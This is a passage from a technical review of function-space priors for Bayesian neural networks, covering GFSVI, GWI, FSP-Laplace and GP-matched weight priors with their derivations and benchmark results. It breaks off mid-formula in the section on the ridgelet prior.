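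with versions of the trace and determinant that extend to operators. With $\gamma=0$ this is the ordinary formula for two Gaussians, and it is infinite here because $C_1$ has no variance in all but finitely many directions. The added $\gamma I$ gives both distributions some variance in every direction, which makes the result finite for any pair of Gaussians.

To estimate it, the program draws $M$ measurement points from a distribution that covers the whole input region and computes the ordinary KL divergence between two Gaussians with covariance matrices

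$$\Sigma_i=K_i(X,X)+\gamma M I,\qquad i=1,2.$$

$K_1$ is the network's covariance function and $K_2$ is the prior's kernel. The estimator adds $\gamma M$ rather than $\gamma$ to the diagonals because the large eigenvalues of a covariance matrix grow in proportion to the number of points.

For $f(x)=wx$ with a standard Gaussian $w$, measurement points 1 and 2, and an RBF prior with variance and length scale 1, the two matrices before regularisation are

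$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.61\\0.61&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's matrix has determinant zero, which makes the logarithm infinite. Adding 0.01 to both diagonals ($\gamma=0.005$ with two points) gives a divergence of about 2.3, and adding 0.0001 ($\gamma=0.00005$) gives 4.6. At $\gamma=10^{-10}$, the value that Cinquin and Bamler use in most experiments, the divergence is 11.2. The divergence is finite in each case, but its value depends on $\gamma$.

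At a fixed set of points, this regularisation is equivalent to the noise that Sun and colleagues added to the fBNN's outputs, so both give the figures 2.3 and 4.6. The two differ as the number of points grows. If the program lists each of the two points 100 times, the divergence rises from 2.3 to 4.6 with a fixed noise variance of 0.01, although the copies contain no new information. With $\gamma M$ on the diagonals and $\gamma=0.005$, it stays at 2.3. The regularised divergence therefore has a definite limit that the estimates can approach. Linearising the network also makes its Gaussian explicit, so training needs neither noise samples nor a spectral estimator.

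$\gamma$ determines how strongly the prior acts. In the same example, with 0.0001 on the diagonals, a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 for $w$, about a tenth of the best value, adds 1.8 to the penalty. With 1 on the diagonals, it adds only 0.14, so the objective hardly discourages overconfidence. Cinquin and Bamler recommend a $\gamma$ just large enough to avoid numerical errors, and as many measurement points as compute allows.

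A theorem bounds the estimator's error by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, but its constants grow roughly as $1/\gamma^3$, so the bound is too loose to be useful at $\gamma=10^{-10}$. Cinquin and Bamler note that the bound may greatly overstate the error. In their plots, the estimate settled quickly except for very rough priors with very small $\gamma$.

The objective is no longer a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and maximising it does not minimise the KL divergence to the exact posterior. Cinquin and Bamler justify this objective with generalised variational inference, which treats learning as a trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, and allows measures of closeness other than the KL divergence. They call the method generalised function-space variational inference (GFSVI).

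### How closely the network follows the prior

On a one-dimensional sine curve with a gap in the data, Cinquin and Bamler found that GFSVI approximated the exact GP better than the fBNN did, especially with a Matérn-1/2 prior, whose functions are continuous but jagged. Ten measurement points were enough for an RBF prior, while the Matérn-1/2 prior needed about 100.

Even with a GP prior and a finite objective, the choice of network architecture mattered. Small ReLU networks underfitted with smooth priors, and with rough priors their uncertainty collapsed, which is the failure the prior is supposed to prevent. Small tanh networks worked with most of the common kernels.

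On five small UCI data sets, the exact GP posterior could be computed for comparison. Measured by the average distance between predictions, GFSVI was closer to it than the fBNN on four of the data sets, and the two were about equal on Energy. On Wine, the distance was 0.057 for GFSVI and 0.122 for the fBNN. An approximate GP with 100 summary points was much closer, at 0.017.

In another test, the models predicted ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys. The GP prior encoded physical properties of fluid motion. GFSVI had a log likelihood of −6.6, compared with −22.7 for FSVI, so the informative prior helped a great deal. The exact GP did better still, at −0.5. Cinquin and Bamler conclude that with a kernel this well suited to the problem, the assumptions built into the network made the predictions worse.

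Over eleven regression data sets, with 500 measurement points drawn uniformly from the input region, GFSVI had the best average rank for log likelihood, 1.5, followed by the fBNN at 2.0. FSVI had 2.7 and Bayes by Backprop 3.5. GFSVI took modestly longer to train than FSVI, at 44 seconds compared with 36 on Boston with 100 measurement points. Computation per step grows as $M^3$, where $M$ is the number of measurement points, so $M$ cannot be very large.

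### Replacing the divergence with a Wasserstein distance

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, had earlier used a different measure of closeness, the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other, so it stays finite even when the two do not overlap. Between Gaussians its square is

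$$W_2^2=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}C_1+\operatorname{Tr}C_2-2\operatorname{Tr}\big[(C_2^{1/2}C_1C_2^{1/2})^{1/2}\big].$$

For the two matrices above it is 1.55, and it needs no $\gamma$. Their method, Gaussian Wasserstein inference (GWI), takes only the posterior mean from an ordinary network and takes the covariance from an approximate GP. Training compares the posterior with the prior only at the training inputs, but the error bars still widen away from the data because the GP's covariance formula returns to the prior variance there.

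The separation has a drawback. With a periodic prior, Cinquin and Bamler found that GWI's error bars were periodic but its mean was not. GWI's results on images were mixed. Wild and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.959 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.864 for an ordinary network. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, GWI scored only 0.618 and the ordinary network 0.809, although GWI was the most accurate classifier in that comparison, at 83.8%. They call the CIFAR-10 detection result competitive, which is hard to accept when a network without any uncertainty method did much better. In regression, GWI had the best average rank across nine UCI data sets, but the comparison left out the fBNN and the exact GP.

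*Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) uses Wasserstein geometry to apply a form of gradient descent directly to distributions over functions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a finite objective

In their tests on tabular data, Cinquin and Bamler used rows from a data set about songs, cut to the same number of columns, as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how FSVI, GFSVI and GWI did on the five data sets where the fBNN fell far behind the exact GP. As before, the scores are accuracies with a single threshold on epistemic uncertainty, not AUROC.

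| Data set | FSVI | GFSVI | GWI | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.705 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.952 |
| Concrete | 0.511 | 0.656 | 0.730 | 0.933 |
| Energy | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Wine | 0.549 | 0.665 | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Yacht | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.563 | 0.787 |

GFSVI beat the fBNN on all five data sets, by about 0.3 on Boston and Energy but by only 0.01 on Yacht. Its measurement points were uniform random inputs unrelated to the songs, so the gain came from the prior and the way training enforced it. A large gap to the exact GP remains on Concrete, Wine and Yacht. On the bigger data sets, the results ranged from 0.521, which is close to guessing, to a perfect score.

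For images, Cinquin and Bamler tried three sources of measurement points. "Noise" below means half training images and half images of uniform random pixels. "Shuffled pixels" means images in which each pixel comes from the same position in a random training image. The scores are again threshold accuracies.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Measurement points | fBNN | FSVI | GFSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
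| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Noise | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.853 |
| | Shuffled pixels | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| | KMNIST | 0.975 | 0.779 | 0.997 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.921 |
| | Shuffled pixels | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.868 |
| | KMNIST | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.980 |

With artificial measurement points, GFSVI was not reliably better than the alternatives. On MNIST it scored at most 0.921, below the 0.928 of Bayes by Backprop, which has no function prior. Its scores were near-perfect only when the measurement points came from KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. The clothing classifier's 0.997 is inflated because these characters resemble the unfamiliar digits it was tested on. But the digit classifier's score also rose, from 0.921 to 0.980, even though its unfamiliar images were clothes, which don't look like handwriting. Real images near the training data can therefore make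 a network uncertain about quite different images.

Drawing measurement points from KMNIST slightly worsened GFSVI's log likelihood on familiar images, from −0.033 to −0.041 on MNIST and from −0.260 to −0.294 on Fashion-MNIST. Choosing measurement points by validation likelihood, as Rudner and colleagues did, could therefore favour the source that makes GFSVI worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

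FSVI's score of 0.779 with KMNIST points also conflicts with the AUROC of 0.998 that Rudner and colleagues obtained for the same three data sets. If the familiar and unfamiliar groups are equally large, a best-threshold accuracy of 0.779 implies an AUROC of at most about 0.90. The two studies used different networks, numbers of measurement points and tuning, and neither shows which of these caused the gap.

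## FSP-Laplace: a Gaussian process prior for an ordinarily trained network

GFSVI needs a regularised divergence because it compares two distributions over functions, and the ordinary divergence between them is infinite. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, avoid comparing distributions at all. They train a single setting of the weights with an ordinary optimiser, add a penalty for functions that are implausible under a GP prior, and then fit a Gaussian around the trained weights, as in the Laplace approximation. (FSP stands for function-space prior.)

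### The most probable function

A Laplace approximation starts from the peak of the posterior. For weights, the peak is the setting with the highest probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Function spaces with infinitely many dimensions have no usable notion of volume. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. If balls of equal size have equal volume, either the small balls have zero volume or the large one has infinite volume, so volume can't be used to define a density.

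Cinquin and colleagues use a weak mode instead. Draw a tube of half-width $r$ around a function, containing every function that stays within $r$ of it at all inputs. The probability of any such tube shrinks to zero as $r$ does, but the ratio between two tubes can settle to a definite value. A function $f^*$ is a weak mode of a distribution $P$ if no other function has a more probable tube in the limit:

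$$\limsup_{r\to0}\frac{P(B_r(f))}{P(B_r(f^*))}\le 1\quad\text{for every } f,$$

where $B_r(f)$ is the tube around $f$. In finitely many dimensions, where densities exist, this gives the ordinary peak.

For a GP with mean $\mu$ and kernel $k$, the ratio of the probability of a tube around $f$ to that of an equally wide tube around $\mu$ tends to $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert f-\mu\rVert_k^2)$ as the tubes shrink, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_k$ is a norm that the kernel defines. Half the squared norm of $f-\mu$ therefore replaces the negative log density.

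### The norm and the training objective

To define the norm, take a finite set $C$ of inputs and let $f(C)$ be the list of values of $f$ there. Many functions pass through these values. The one with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the points of $C$, and its squared norm is $f(C)^{\top}K(C,C)^{-1}f(C)$. The squared norm of $f$ itself is the supremum over all finite sets:

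$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2=\sup_C\; f(C)^{\top}K(C,C)^{-1}f(C).$$

The functions for which this is finite make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm is large for functions that vary faster than is likely under the kernel. With an RBF kernel of variance and length scale 1, a function with the value 1 at two inputs 0.1 apart has a squared norm of at least 1.0. If the values are instead 1 and −1, the squared norm is at least 401.

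Training minimises the data loss plus half the squared norm of the network's deviation from the prior mean:

$$R(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i;w))+\tfrac12\lVert f(\cdot\,;w)-\mu\rVert_k^2.$$

The penalty replaces weight decay and depends on the weights only through the function they produce. Rudner and colleagues' empirical prior led to a similar penalty, but its kernel came from a network's features, so a modeller could not choose a period or length scale.

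The link between this objective and a weak mode is not fully proved. The search covers only functions that the network can represent, and the GP gives that set probability zero. Cinquin and colleagues first study a relaxed problem that allows any function but penalises its distance from this set. They prove that the best functions for this problem are weak modes of a relaxed posterior. As the distance penalty grows, a sequence of these functions converges to a minimiser of the original objective. They conjecture that this minimiser is a weak mode of the posterior restricted to the network's functions.

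The argument also holds only if the network functions have a finite norm. On a bounded region, tanh networks have one under Matérn kernels, which require only a limited number of derivatives. Under the RBF kernel, neither ReLU nor tanh networks have a finite norm, apart from trivial cases. For example, two ReLU units can produce $y=|x|$. Evaluated at $-h$, 0 and $h$, its quadratic form under the RBF kernel is 5.0 for $h=1$, 202 for $h=0.1$ and about 20,000 for $h=0.01$. As with the fBNN's divergence, the exact quantity is infinite, and training works because it uses a finite set of points.

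### Estimating the norm during training

At each step, the program draws a batch of $b$ training examples and a fresh set $C$ of measurement points, which Cinquin and colleagues call context points. It multiplies the batch's negative log likelihood by $n/b$ and adds

$$\tfrac12\,(f(C;w)-\mu(C))^{\top}K(C,C)^{-1}(f(C;w)-\mu(C)).$$

The penalty therefore counts once for the whole data set, and its influence shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the prior's influence in an NCP or an fBNN.

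By the definition of the norm, any finite $C$ gives an underestimate. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) describes this as a general limit of estimating such norms from finite data. The penalty is therefore too weak at each step, but redrawing the points eventually applies it to every part of the chosen region. Each step requires solving a linear system with one unknown per point and running the network at every point, so $C$ has to stay small.

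### A Gaussian over the weights

The objective does not define a probability distribution over weights. Where rescaling leaves the function unchanged, $R(w)$ is constant along a path that runs to infinity, so $e^{-R(w)}$ can have an infinite integral. Linearising the network around the trained weights $w^*$ mostly removes this difficulty. The linearised network is

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w^*)+J(x)(w-w^*).$$

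Each entry of $J(x)$ is a function of the input: how much the output at $x$ changes when one particular weight changes. Call these the feature functions. With the linearised network in it, the penalty is quadratic in $w$, so it amounts to a Gaussian prior on the weights that encodes the GP's beliefs. The inverse of the posterior covariance, called the precision, is approximately

$$\Lambda=J(C)^{\top}K(C,C)^{-1}J(C)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x_i)^{\top}H_i\,J(x_i),$$

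where $H_i$ is the curvature of the data loss with respect to the output ($1/\sigma^2$ for Gaussian noise). An ordinary Laplace approximation has the same second term but the identity matrix divided by the prior variance as its first. In weight directions where the loss is flat along with the penalty, the Gaussian is undefined, and the method sets the variance there to zero.

The set $C$ in this formula can be much larger than in training, since the computation happens only once. Cinquin and colleagues used 25,000 points for images. To keep the matrices manageable, they work only with products of matrices and vectors:

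1. Apply Lanczos iteration, which finds the main directions of a matrix from such products, to $K(C,C)$. The result is a thin matrix $L$ with $LL^{\top}\approx K(C,C)^{-1}$.
2. Compute $J(C)^{\top}L$ by automatic differentiation, without storing $J(C)$. A singular value decomposition of the result gives $r$ directions in weight space.
3. Restrict $\Lambda$ to those directions, which leaves an $r\times r$ matrix, and invert it.
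4. Drop the directions with the largest posterior variance, one at a time, until the variance at every measurement point is no greater than the GP's prior variance there.

With a million weights and 500 directions, the program stores about 500 million numbers instead of $10^{12}$.

Step 4 relies on the fact that data never raise the variance in exact Gaussian inference. Rounding errors can make the variance explode here, so some safeguard is necessary. But the step completely removes directions where capping the variance would have been enough. These are the most uncertain directions, so removing them errs towards overconfidence.

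Step 3 has a similar weakness. On small problems, Cinquin and colleagues found that between one part in ten million and 1.3% of $\Lambda$ lies outside the chosen directions, an amount they call negligible. But a small precision in those other directions means a large variance, which the method sets to zero. This is harmless if changing the weights in those directions hardly affects any output, but if it affects outputs away from the measurement points, the error bars there are too narrow.

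### What remains of the prior far from the data

The result is the GP prior projected onto the functions that the linearised network can represent, "zeroing out the probability mass in the remaining directions", as Cinquin and colleagues put it. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that the square root of the sum of a GP's posterior variance and the noise variance equals the worst error that its mean prediction can make over all functions of norm at most 1, with noise included. After the projection, this worst case covers only combinations of the feature functions. Suppose a curve fits the data and then bulges in a gap between them. If no combination of the feature functions is near zero at the data and large in the gap, the error bars do not account for that curve, even if it is quite plausible under the original GP prior.

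How much this matters depends on the kernel. An RBF prior has nearly all its variance in a few smooth directions, which a network can often reproduce, whereas a Matérn-1/2 prior spreads its variance over many rough ones. Accordingly, rough priors needed more measurement points in Cinquin and colleagues' one-dimensional plots.

Beyond the measurement points, the feature functions, rather than the kernel, determine how the network's uncertainty changes with $x$. The network $f(x)=wx$ has a single feature function, $x$. With measurement points at 1 and 2 and an RBF kernel of variance and length scale 1, the method gives $w$ a prior standard deviation of 0.50. The standard deviation of the output is then 1.0 at $x=2$ and about 10 at $x=20$, whereas the GP's is 1 everywhere. ReLU networks behave broadly similarly far from the measurement points because their feature functions keep growing. In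 a tanh network, the feature functions level off as the hidden units saturate, and the error bars approach a constant that need not match the GP's.

The mean also does not return to the prior automatically, unlike that of an exact GP. It is the trained network's output, and only the penalty pulls it towards the prior mean, at the points where training applies the penalty. Outside the region those points cover, the network's architecture can determine how it extrapolates.

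### Tasks with a known structure

The first tests fitted a tanh network with two layers of 50 units to noisy points from $y=\sin(2\pi x)$, with no data between −0.5 and 0.5. Changing only the kernel made the sampled functions smoother, rougher or periodic, although they were periodic only within the range of the measurement points. On a classification task with two interlocking crescents, an ordinary network and its Laplace approximation stayed confident beyond the data, while the mean of FSP-Laplace returned to zero there and its variance rose. With only 3 or 5 measurement points, the error bars were still useful but no longer reflected the prior accurately.

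Two scientific tasks used informative priors. The first was to forecast carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa from the first 70% of a 1974–2024 record. The prior used a kernel from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, and all the networks also received sine and cosine features with a yearly period. The second was the ocean-current task on which GFSVI had a log likelihood of −6.6.

| Method | Mauna Loa, squared error | Mauna Loa, log likelihood | Currents, squared error | Currents, log likelihood |
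|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| fBNN | 38.38 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.3 |
| Ordinary Laplace | 28.26 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Exact GP | 35.66 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

On the currents, FSP-Laplace had a better log likelihood than even the exact GP. The ordinary Laplace approximation had only about twice FSP-Laplace's squared error, so its far worse log likelihood must come from error bars that were much too narrow. Cinquin and colleagues fixed its prior scale at 1 for this task, and tuning the scale might have improved its results.

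The Mauna Loa results are less reassuring. FSP-Laplace had by far the smallest squared error, a quarter of the exact GP's, so the network's own mean was an advantage there. But its log likelihood was much worse than the GP's. According to Cinquin and colleagues, all the networks underestimated the noise, which made their forecasts overconfident even with a kernel designed for this record.

### Unfamiliar images and tabular data

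For images, Cinquin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing and used the other data set as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each image by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The table shows how accurately the best single entropy threshold separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Method | Digit classifier, clothes unfamiliar | Clothing classifier, digits unfamiliar |
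|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace, KMNIST measurement points | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| FSP-Laplace, random pixels | 0.895 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary Laplace | 0.907 | 0.801 |
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 0.889 | 0.794 |
| Approximate GP | 0.904 | 0.938 |

With random pixels as measurement points, the GP prior did not really improve on an ordinary network. As with GFSVI, the scores were near-perfect only with KMNIST measurement points. The clothing classifier's score is inflated for the same reason.

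Only the training penalty used KMNIST images, while the covariance used points spread evenly through the space of pixel values. The improvement therefore came from training, most likely because the penalty pulled the class scores towards zero on images broadly similar to KMNIST. The Gaussian over the weights may have added little. The entropies of unfamiliar images fit this explanation, since they clustered near the maximum, where all ten classes are equally probable.

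The penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 98.9% on digits and 90.9% on clothing, compared with 98.7% and 90.0% for the ordinary network.

On eleven regression data sets, the prior again gave no general advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs, which were again taken from the song data. The table shows the five data sets small enough for an exact GP.

| Data set | FSP-Laplace | fBNN | Ordinary Laplace | Exact GP |
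|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.923 | 0.754 | 0.913 | 0.948 |
| Concrete | 0.914 | 0.585 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Energy | 1.000 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wine | 0.591 | 0.541 | 0.763 | 0.812 |
| Yacht | 0.973 | 0.594 | 0.851 | 0.842 |

FSP-Laplace beat the fBNN on ten of the eleven datasets and tied on the other. It also came much closer to the exact GP, and did better than the GP on Concrete and Yacht. But the ordinary Laplace approximation, with a plain Gaussian on the weights, had a slightly better average rank than FSP-Laplace (1.73 against 1.82). FSP-Laplace failed most clearly on Wine. For log likelihood on familiar data, the ordinary network with weight decay and no epistemic uncertainty had the best average rank (1.36), while FSP-Laplace and the fBNN tied at 1.64.

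Cinquin and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, in which a program uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to decide where to evaluate a resource-intensive function next. On low-dimensional problems, FSP-Laplace found better solutions than the ordinary Laplace approximation, and found them sooner. It performed about as well as a GP on most of these problems and clearly better on one involving a differential equation. In higher dimensions, the three methods performed comparably. The ordinary Laplace approximation was often too slow to run in full, so on four of the six problems it used only the diagonal of its curvature matrix, which may have worsened its results.

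### Costs, software and later tests

Unlike an ordinary Laplace approximation, FSP-Laplace needs its own penalty during training, so an existing network has to be retrained. A single graphics card with 11 GB of memory was enough for every experiment, so the hardware requirements are modest, at least at this scale. Cinquin and colleagues expect the method to work best where people can express what they know as a GP, and they say it is still unclear how to find good function priors for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

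Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) included FSP-Laplace as an option in their open-source library, described in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*. They reproduced the sine-curve experiment with a periodic and a Matérn-5/2 kernel, but compared the results with an ordinary Laplace approximation only by eye. This is not an independent replication, because Pförtner and Hennig worked on both the method and the library. Weber and colleagues warn that the prior acts only at the measurement points, and that uncertainty elsewhere can be badly calibrated if those points give poor coverage.

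*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* applies the same quadratic penalty to a network that outputs how fast a ship's position, speed and course change. The 20 to 50 measurement points stay fixed, so the program inverts the kernel matrix only once. The penalty constrains only the rates of change, and two networks that agree at every measurement point can still predict different routes.

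Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took a version of FSP-Laplace that treats only the last layer as uncertain, trained it on white wines, and measured how well its epistemic uncertainty identified red wines. Its AUROC was 0.950, compared with 0.933 for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 0.979 for an exact GP. A simple measure of distance from the training data, which does not model wine quality, reached 0.982.

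Wizgall and colleagues then matched the red and white wines for distance from the training data, so that the reds differed only in their unusual combinations of properties. FSP-Laplace fell to 0.497, which is chance level. The last-layer Laplace approximation fell to 0.424 and the GP to 0.566, while an ensemble of ordinary networks did best at 0.666. In this version, training applied the penalty only at training inputs, and the kernel's variance and length scale stayed at 1, so a better-chosen prior might have done better. But the exact GP's score suggests that a distance-based prior helps little when unfamiliar inputs are no further from the training data than familiar ones.

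The same experiments support the concern about feature functions. A network can map unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as its training data, and a last layer then cannot distinguish them. Wizgall and colleagues retrained the networks with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and in practice preserved distances between inputs better. For FSP-Laplace and the other methods that take their uncertainty from one network's features, this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. For the two Laplace methods, the improvement was larger in deeper networks.

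## Weight priors tuned to imitate a Gaussian process

FSP-Laplace applies its GP penalty at every step of training. A modeller can instead use the GP before training, to choose a prior on the weights under which the untrained network produces functions that resemble draws from the GP. The weights are then updated on the data with Bayes' theorem, as in any BNN, and any method of inference for weights can be used. The training objective contains no divergence between functions, so it avoids the fBNN's infinite KL divergence.

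Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2017), in *Mapping Gaussian Process Priors to Bayesian Neural Networks*, chose the prior by minimising the KL divergence between the network's outputs and the GP's. The divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{net}}\,\|\,p_{\text{GP}}]=-\mathbb E_{\text{net}}[\log p_{\text{GP}}(f)]+\mathbb E_{\text{net}}[\log p_{\text{net}}(f)].$$

The first part is easy to estimate from sampled functions. The second needs the density of the network's outputs, which nobody can write down. Without the second part, the best network would output zero everywhere, because zeros are the most probable values under a zero-mean GP. According to Tran and colleagues, Flam-Shepherd and colleagues essentially minimised only the first part and relied on early stopping. Their follow-up, *Characterizing and Warping the Function space of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), trained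 a second network to generate the weights so that the BNN fitted samples from the GP.

### Matching by Wasserstein distance

Tran and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which can be estimated from samples alone. For example, suppose the one-weight network $f(x)=wx$ has a standard Gaussian prior on $w$. At $x=1$ and $x=2$, the squared Wasserstein distance between its outputs and those of an RBF prior is 1.55. Reducing the standard deviation of $w$ to 0.55 lowers this to 0.51. No other prior on $w$ does better, because the network can produce only straight lines through the origin.

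For larger networks they use a version of the distance with a convenient second form:

$$W_1=\max_{c}\;\mathbb E_{\text{GP}}\big[c(f^X)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{net}}\big[c(f^X)\big].$$

Here $f^X$ lists the outputs at a measurement set $X$, and $c$ can be any function whose value changes by no more than the distance between its arguments. A separate network with two layers of 200 units represents $c$. Each round draws a new measurement set and batches of functions from the GP and the BNN, then trains $c$ for 200 steps to tell the GP functions from the BNN functions. It then takes one step on the parameters of the weight prior to make the two harder to tell apart. When the KL divergence was the objective, the match improved for a few iterations and then got worse, even with the spectral estimator from the fBNN.

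On tabular data, each measurement set has 100 points, of which 70% are training inputs and the rest are drawn uniformly from the input domain. The prior therefore depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The target is usually a mixture of GPs whose variance and length scales are drawn from log-normal distributions, so it is not strictly a Gaussian function prior.

They tuned three families of weight prior. The simplest gives each weight and bias an independent Gaussian, with one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer, so a network with two hidden layers has only six numbers to tune. The second, a hierarchical prior, draws those variances from inverse-gamma distributions, and they tuned the parameters of those distributions. The most flexible family passes Gaussian weights through a normalizing flow, a sequence of invertible transformations that can make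 the weights depend on one another. It matched the GP closely in a one-dimensional test, but the number of parameters in the flow grows with the number of weights, so they used it only for small regression networks.

For inference, they used stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which estimates gradients from small batches of data and corrects for the resulting noise. On four of five regression data sets, its test errors were close to those of a carefully tuned full-data sampler. The method avoids the simple Gaussian posteriors of variational methods, but it is slow. On CIFAR-10, it took 10,000 steps between saved samples.

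*Imposing Functional Priors on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also relies on sampling, but treats the GP itself as an implicit prior over the weights.

### How much the tuning improves predictions

The table gives the NLPD on five regression data sets for networks with two hidden layers of tanh units. The untuned Gaussian prior is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ on every weight.

| Data set | Untuned Gaussian | Tuned Gaussian | Untuned hierarchical | Tuned hierarchical |
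|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.541 | 2.475 | 2.489 | 2.458 |
| Concrete | 3.114 | 3.028 | 3.066 | 3.024 |
| Energy | 0.471 | 0.347 | 0.648 | 0.392 |
| Protein | 2.892 | 2.752 | 2.760 | 2.748 |
| Wine | 0.983 | 0.915 | 0.974 | 0.922 |

The tuned Gaussian prior did better than the untuned one on all eight data sets, though only slightly on two. With eight hidden layers, it lost this advantage on several data sets, including Energy, where its NLPD was 0.657 against 0.636, and Protein, where it was 2.933 against 2.919. One variance per layer may not be enough to correct for the effect of depth on the functions. The tuned hierarchical prior still did better than the untuned Gaussian on both, with NLPDs of 0.562 and 2.802.

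In classification, much of the improvement had little to do with the GP. When Tran and colleagues tuned the Gaussian prior to imitate a GP on a data set of printed letters, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.9%. But the hierarchical prior reached 97.4% without tuning, and tuning it added only 0.3 points. The main benefit there seems to come from letting each layer's scale vary.

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. A 20-layer residual network was 85.3% accurate with the untuned Gaussian prior and 86.9% with the tuned one. The untuned hierarchical prior gave 87.3% and the tuned one 88.2%, slightly above an ensemble of five ordinary networks (87.8%). Sharpening the posterior of the untuned Gaussian, as in the cold posterior effect, gave 87.7%, which was better than matching the Gaussian prior to a GP.

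With a smaller image classifier, each network drawn from the untuned prior assigned nearly all MNIST digits to a single class. After the prior was tuned to imitate a GP with variance 1, each network drawn from it spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes, which is a far more sensible belief before seeing any labels.

Tran and colleagues also searched for the best prior variances by cross-validation. A network with one hidden layer had four variances to set, and testing 6,561 combinations of them took almost three months of processor time. The resulting settings were marginally better than those found by matching a GP. Imitating a GP therefore gives a good weight prior with little computation, but not the best possible one. Their method also beat the fBNN on most regression data sets, but the two differ in both inference and prior, so the comparison does not isolate the effect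 of either.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

In a one-dimensional test, Tran and colleagues removed the data from part of an interval and fitted networks with three hidden layers. The untuned priors led to overconfident predictions in this gap, while the tuned priors kept the variance and length scale of the GP there. The test favoured the tuned priors because the uniform measurement points covered the gap.

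The image tests were harder because, for CIFAR-10, the matching used only training images, 32 at a time. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images blurred or otherwise corrupted at five levels of severity. With the residual network, the tuned hierarchical prior had better accuracy and NLPD than the ensemble at every level. It was also better on clean images, so part of this lead comes from its higher accuracy in general.

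To test a more distinct shift, they trained a network on MNIST digits and showed it letters. Predictions on the letters had higher entropy with the tuned priors than with the untuned priors or the ensemble. They plotted the two sets of entropies separately and did not compute an AUROC, so the result is hard to compare with those of FSVI or GFSVI.

After ten rounds of active learning, the tuned Gaussian prior lowered the RMSE on Concrete from 5.49 to 5.04 but slightly raised it on Energy, from 0.442 to 0.461.

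### The ridgelet prior

Tuning by gradient descent comes with no guarantee that the network's functions will end up close to the GP's. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020), in *The Ridgelet Prior*, replaced the optimisation with a formula that has such a guarantee. It uses the ridgelet transform, which expresses a function as a continuous mixture of hidden units. For an activation $\phi$ and a suitable partner function $\psi$,

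$$R[f](u,c)=\int\psi(u\cdot x+c)\,f(x)\,dx,\qquad f(x)=\int\phi(u\cdot x+c)\,R[f](u,c)\,du\,dc.$$

Replacing the second integral with a sum over $N$ random hidden units gives a network with one hidden layer, whose output weights are scaled values of $R[f]$. Replacing the first with a sum over $D$ grid points makes each output weight a weighted sum of the function's values on the grid. In matrix form, $v=\Psi f^{D}$, where $f^D$ lists those values and $\Psi$ depends on the hidden units. If $f$ is a draw from a zero-mean GP, then $f^D$ is Gaussian with covariance $K$, and so

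$$v\mid\text{hidden units}\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;\Psi K\Psi^{\top}\big).$$

In the ridgelet prior, the hidden weights and biases keep independent Gaussians, but the output weights are correlated, with a covariance that depends on the hidden units. Sampling a function means drawing the hidden units and the GP's values on the grid, then multiplying those values by $\Psi$. The construction needs no training data.

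The guarantee applies to one hidden layer and a bounded region inside the cube $[-S,S]^d$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. The kernel must be differentiable, which rules out the jagged Matérn-1/2. Let $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviations of the hidden weights and biases. For a bounded activation such as tanh, the root mean squared difference between a GP draw and its network version, at the worst input in the region, is at most a constant times

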